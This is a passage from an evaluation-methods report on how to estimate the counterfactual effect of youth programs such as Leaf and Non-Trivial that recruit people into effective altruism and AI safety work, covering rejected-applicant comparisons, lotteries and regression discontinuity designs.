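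### Whether 40 alumni means 35 extra people or 5

A commenter in the 2023 dispute thought an evaluation of Atlas should assess how well it found and developed talent "that would not otherwise exist". This is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the program. Nobody can observe what they would have done, and it can make an enormous difference to any conclusion about how well the program worked.

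Suppose the 40 alumni all came from a group of exactly 500:

| | If few would have entered the field anyway | If many would have |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would have entered without the program | 1% | 7% |
| Number who would have entered without it | 5 | 35 |
| Number who did enter | 40 | 40 |
| Extra people because of the program | 35 | 5 |

Leaf and Non-Trivial select for ability and an interest in doing good, so some of their students would surely have found these organizations by themselves. The programs could publish the same list of alumni whether that was true of one student in 100 or one in 14.

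There is a little evidence that the programs reach some teenagers who have had little contact with effective altruism and related ideas. Half of Leaf's winter 2026 students reported no contact in the previous three months with effective altruism, 80,000 Hours, Non-Trivial or Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in the rationality community. Only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such sources. Someone who had met Non-Trivial alumni while working at 80,000 Hours commented that the program seemed to have been either the alumni's first contact with these ideas or their first real chance to use them.

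A student who has not heard of AI safety at 16 may still hear of it at 19. Many universities have groups devoted to it, and most people in the effective altruism movement joined as adults. If a participant would have entered the field anyway, the program may only have started that career three years earlier. This has some value, especially to anyone who thinks the next few years will be decisive for AI, but much less than a whole career that would not otherwise have happened.

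Even 35 extra people might add less than 35 people's worth of work. MATS and similar programs turn many applicants away, so an alumnus who gets a place usually takes it from someone else, and the gain is only the difference between the two applicants. The gain is larger when the alumnus fills a job that would otherwise have stayed empty or founds something new.

The programs could still be worth the money at the lower figure. Five extra people out of 500 is one in 100. If each additional career is worth $1 million, Non-Trivial needs only one in 278 to break even. But the comparison assumes that the roles turn into careers and that the 500 are typical of all the students the programs paid for.

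### Comparisons with rejected applicants

One way to estimate what participants would have done without the program is to follow people who almost got in. Impact Academy surveyed the 30 best applicants it had rejected from its six-month program, leaving out those already deeply involved in effective altruism. It offered each of the 30 a $20 gift card for replying.

Of the fellows, 92% said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good. So did 71% of the rejected applicants who replied, although most of them had not done a similar program. People in their early twenties often change their plans, and few describe the change as being for the worse. Comparing the two groups reduces the apparent effect from 92 percentage points to 21.

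Even the 21-point estimate is very uncertain, because only 14 of the 30 rejected applicants replied. Ten of them reported a change. The true share among rejected applicants would be 33% if none of the other 16 had changed their careers, and 87% if all of them had. The effect could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 59 points, and that range doesn't account for Impact Academy having ranked the fellows higher to begin with.

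Impact Academy also tried to put a number on each fellow's counterfactual effect. Its staff scored the person's expected contribution before and after the program, then multiplied the difference by the share they thought the program had caused. In its example, an imaginary fellow goes from 2 to 10 and the program deserves 10% of the credit:

(10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

With 50% of the credit, the same fellow would count for 4. The result depends heavily on a percentage that neither the staff nor the fellow can really know. About four of the 21 fellows accounted for most of the total, so a few such guesses determined how successful the program looked.

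Leaf made a similar comparison with teenagers. Three months after the 2023 Oxford camp, Harris and the researcher Michael Noetel surveyed students who had attended and applicants whom Leaf had narrowly rejected, adjusting statistically for differences between the two groups. They found some positive changes, but seemingly too few to justify the camp's cost. This survey led Harris to give up residential programs.

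Leaf's study of its camp is the most rigorous that any of these programs is known to have done. The director ended his most ambitious project because of the result, so he is probably not exaggerating it. But Leaf has published only a short description and offered the detailed document on request. The camp had about 50 places, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and three months is too short to learn what a 17-year-old will do after university.

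Students on Leaf's first online history course reported a bigger rise in their interest in effective altruism than students at the Oxford camp had. But the camp did badly when its students were compared with rejected applicants, a harder test that Leaf does not seem to have applied to its online students.

### A lottery among near-equals

Choosing some students by lottery would show the program's effect more clearly. In 2026 Non-Trivial had 3,823 applicants for its foundations program and accepted 532. It could have accepted the best 332 outright and filled the other 200 places by lottery from the next 400 applicants. The 200 winners and 200 losers would be alike on average in motivation and family background as well as puzzle scores. Any large difference between them five years later would almost certainly come from the program.

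If the program raised the share entering the field from 1% to 8%, about 16 winners and two losers would be working in it. If it raised the share from 7% to 8%, the numbers would be about 16 and 14, a gap that chance could easily erase or reverse. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting the larger effect would take roughly 130 students in each group, while detecting the smaller one would take about 11,000, far more than Non-Trivial could ever enroll. One lottery could therefore distinguish a large effect from a small one, but it could not show whether a small effect existed at all.

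Of those 400 applicants, 200 would miss out under any system, and a narrow difference in puzzle scores is partly luck, though some applicants would still think it unfair to lose a place by chance. Such lotteries are also practical. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen studied GAIN, a mentoring program for Africans hoping to do doctorates abroad, by admitting people at random from a group of high-performing candidates.

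Applicants who lost the lottery might attend Leaf instead. The study would then measure Non-Trivial's effect relative to the alternatives, which is what a funder choosing between them needs to know.

A program that will not admit students by lottery can still estimate its effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. Suppose it admits everyone who scores at least 60. Students with higher scores will probably do better later whether or not they are admitted, but only the program should make those who scored 60 do much better than those who scored 59. The size of any sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff is therefore an estimate of the program's effect.

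This works only if the program sticks closely to its scores when admitting applicants and those near the cutoff are similar. Many of Non-Trivial's applicants seem to be. In 2026 it accepted 23 of Leaf's winter students whom it had first rejected, because they had since done well in Leaf's courses.

One university group found no relationship between the scores it gave fellowship applicants and how involved they later became. *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted* reports that scores at the London School of Economics did predict involvement to some extent, but that applicants with better writing scores became less involved. When scores are this unreliable, it is harder to choose the right students but easier to find a fair comparison group for them.

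Neither design would reveal much about the effect on the strongest applicants, because a program would always admit them. That gap is serious if a few exceptional people do most of the good, although those people are also the most likely to have succeeded without help.

The discontinuity study could begin with past applicants. Those who applied to Non-Trivial in 2023 are now mostly between 17 and 23, and the older ones are starting to choose careers. Many jobs and publications are public, so the researchers would not have to rely on survey responses. They would need permission to use the applications of people who applied as minors. Future application forms could ask for that permission. Leaf planned to begin tracking its alumni's university and career choices in 2026, and it could track the applicants it narrowly rejected in the same way.
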